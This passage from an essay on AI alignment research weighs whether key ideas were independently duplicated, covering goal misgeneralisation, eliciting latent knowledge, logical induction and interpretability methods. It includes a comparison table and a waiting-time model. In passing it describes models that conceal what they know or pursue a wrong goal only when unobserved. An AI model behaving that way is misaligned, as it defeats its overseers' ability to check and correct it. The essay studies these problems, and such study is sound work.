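The question Hubinger and colleagues asked in 2019 about learned goals has no clear independent duplicate. Several of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where people had discussed a similar danger a few years earlier under the name "optimization daemons". In 2021, researchers who already knew the 2019 paper demonstrated the problem in a video game. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level, then moved the coin. The agent often ran to the end and ignored the coin.

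A looser match appeared outside alignment in 2020, when Robert Geirhos and colleagues described *shortcut learning*. This happens when a network relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data, such as grass in pictures of cows. The cause is the same as in the green exits example. But a network that mistakes grass for a cow isn't pursuing a goal, and the 2019 paper was largely about what a capable system with the wrong goal might do. Whether anyone else had the same idea depends on whether that part is essential to it.

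The problem of eliciting latent knowledge divides in a similar way. Li and colleagues cite several papers from 2022 whose findings suggest that language models sometimes know more than they say. They also found that a simple classifier that read a model's activations was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. So within about eighteen months, several groups were working on the visible half of the problem, although some may have read the 2021 report. Nobody seems to have independently stated the harder half, which is how to tell whether a system reports what it knows or what people would believe.

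Logical induction has no known duplicate, even a partial one. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Others had long connected probability with betting, but people who know the subject have judged that nobody else was close to this result.

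The evidence that these three contributions are singletons comes from citations in the original papers and their successors, and from the opinions of people in the field. Such evidence is weak, since until 2012 it would have led LessWrong's contributors to count cooperation between programs as their own discovery. Nobody appears to have searched economics, philosophy or statistics systematically for versions of the three under other names.

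### The cases compared

| Contribution | Versions and dates | What they shared | Evidence on independence | Lead | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Conjecture, December 2022; Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | The method and the reason for it | Parallel work, but a common source and frequent contact | 10 months | A popular tool whose quality is hard to measure |
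| Steering vectors | Turner's post, May 2023; Li and colleagues, June 2023 | Shifting activations in a chosen direction | Turner calls the work independent; Li cites Turner | Under a month | Many variants, which often do worse than prompting |
| Inoculation prompting | Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, October 2025 | Nearly the whole method | They found the overlap while testing it, but had a contact in common | None | Follow-up studies within a year |
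| Cooperation between programs | Howard, 1988; Tennenholtz, 2004; LessWrong, about 2009 | The basic strategy | Slepnev's statement in 2012 | 5 to 21 years | Programs that use proofs |
| Learned goals | Hubinger, 2019; game experiment, 2021 | The danger | The later group knew the earlier paper | 2 years before the experiment | Vocabulary and experiments |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Alignment Research Center, 2021; several groups, 2022–2023 | The gap between what models know and say | Unclear | Up to 18 months, for the visible half | Research on reading activations |
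| Logical induction | Garrabrant, 2016 | No second version known | None | Unknown | Mostly theoretical |

The table has only seven cases, all chosen by hand. The first four were included partly because someone had already noticed a duplicate, so their share of the table can't be used to estimate how common duplicates are in alignment. The leads are also not strictly comparable. A gap between two independent groups estimates how much later the idea would have appeared without the first group, whereas the two years for learned goals is only the time until someone tested the idea.

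### Does an early author gain only time?

Some argue that conceptual work in alignment is hard to replace because few people see the problems before AI systems display them. The field's small size gives this argument some support. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* credits one researcher, Paul Christiano, with both eliciting latent knowledge and iterated amplification, a plan for training a model to imitate what a person could do with help from many copies of the current model. With so few people posing questions, losing one researcher could plausibly leave a question unasked for years.

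The opposing view is that people will notice the problem once it appears in capable models. The same essay leans toward this view, arguing that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical" and that alignment will probably progress similarly. If so, an early author gains some time, but others would have asked the question anyway.

The waiting-time arithmetic can express the disagreement if the annual chance of independent discovery changes. Suppose it is *h*₁ for the first *T* years, until models show the behaviour, and *h*₂ afterwards. The mean wait is then

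(1 − (1 − *h*₁)^*T*)/*h*₁ + (1 − *h*₁)^*T*/*h*₂.

If *h*₁ is 2 percent, *h*₂ is 50 percent and models show the behaviour after five years, the mean wait is about 6.6 years. If the chance stayed at 2 percent, the mean wait would be 50 years. The two sides can therefore agree that hardly anyone sees the problem today but disagree greatly about how long others would take to find it, because they disagree about *T* and *h*₂.

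Inoculation prompting fits the second side well. Within eight months of the report on emergent misalignment, two groups had found the same remedy, and Chen and colleagues had found a closely related one. But the argument assumes that the behaviour will be visible. In the vault example, the system's answers look right to the people checking them, so they may see no failure to investigate. They might also miss a model that pursued the wrong goal only when nobody was watching. For such problems, *h*₂ might be little higher than *h*₁, and an early author could gain much more than a few years.

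Even a short lead can matter if the problem is dangerous when it first appears, because a method that arrives a year after capable systems start to misbehave may be too late for the first of them. But people who work before the systems exist can't easily test their ideas. Researchers at Conjecture, for example, found that results from a real language model differed enough from their artificial data to need further experiments.

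A lead may also do harm. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, so much that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. If that is right, publishing an idea a year early may also bring forward the systems that make it necessary. Anyone estimating the value of an early contribution would then have to count both effects.

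### Methods, concepts and problem definitions

The evidence that contributions are replaceable is strongest for empirical methods. For all three methods, another group published something similar within a year, and for two of them within weeks. Losing any one of these groups would probably have delayed the method by months. As with public-key cryptography, though, the earlier ideas that prompted the methods, such as superposition, may have been harder to replace.

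The evidence on whether concepts are often duplicated is mixed. People in separate communities thought of cooperation between programs, probably because the prisoner's dilemma was already famous and the simplest strategy can be stated in one line. Logical induction required more specialised knowledge and has no known duplicate. Fewer people were also looking for it, so we can't tell from these two cases whether duplication depended on the type of concept or on how many people were searching.

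The evidence on problem definitions is even weaker. Others took up parts of both questions within about two years, which suggests that someone else would have stated those parts fairly soon. It is much less clear how long anyone would have taken to state the rest. Most people who might have done so read the same few forums, so publication there would have kept them from stating it independently.
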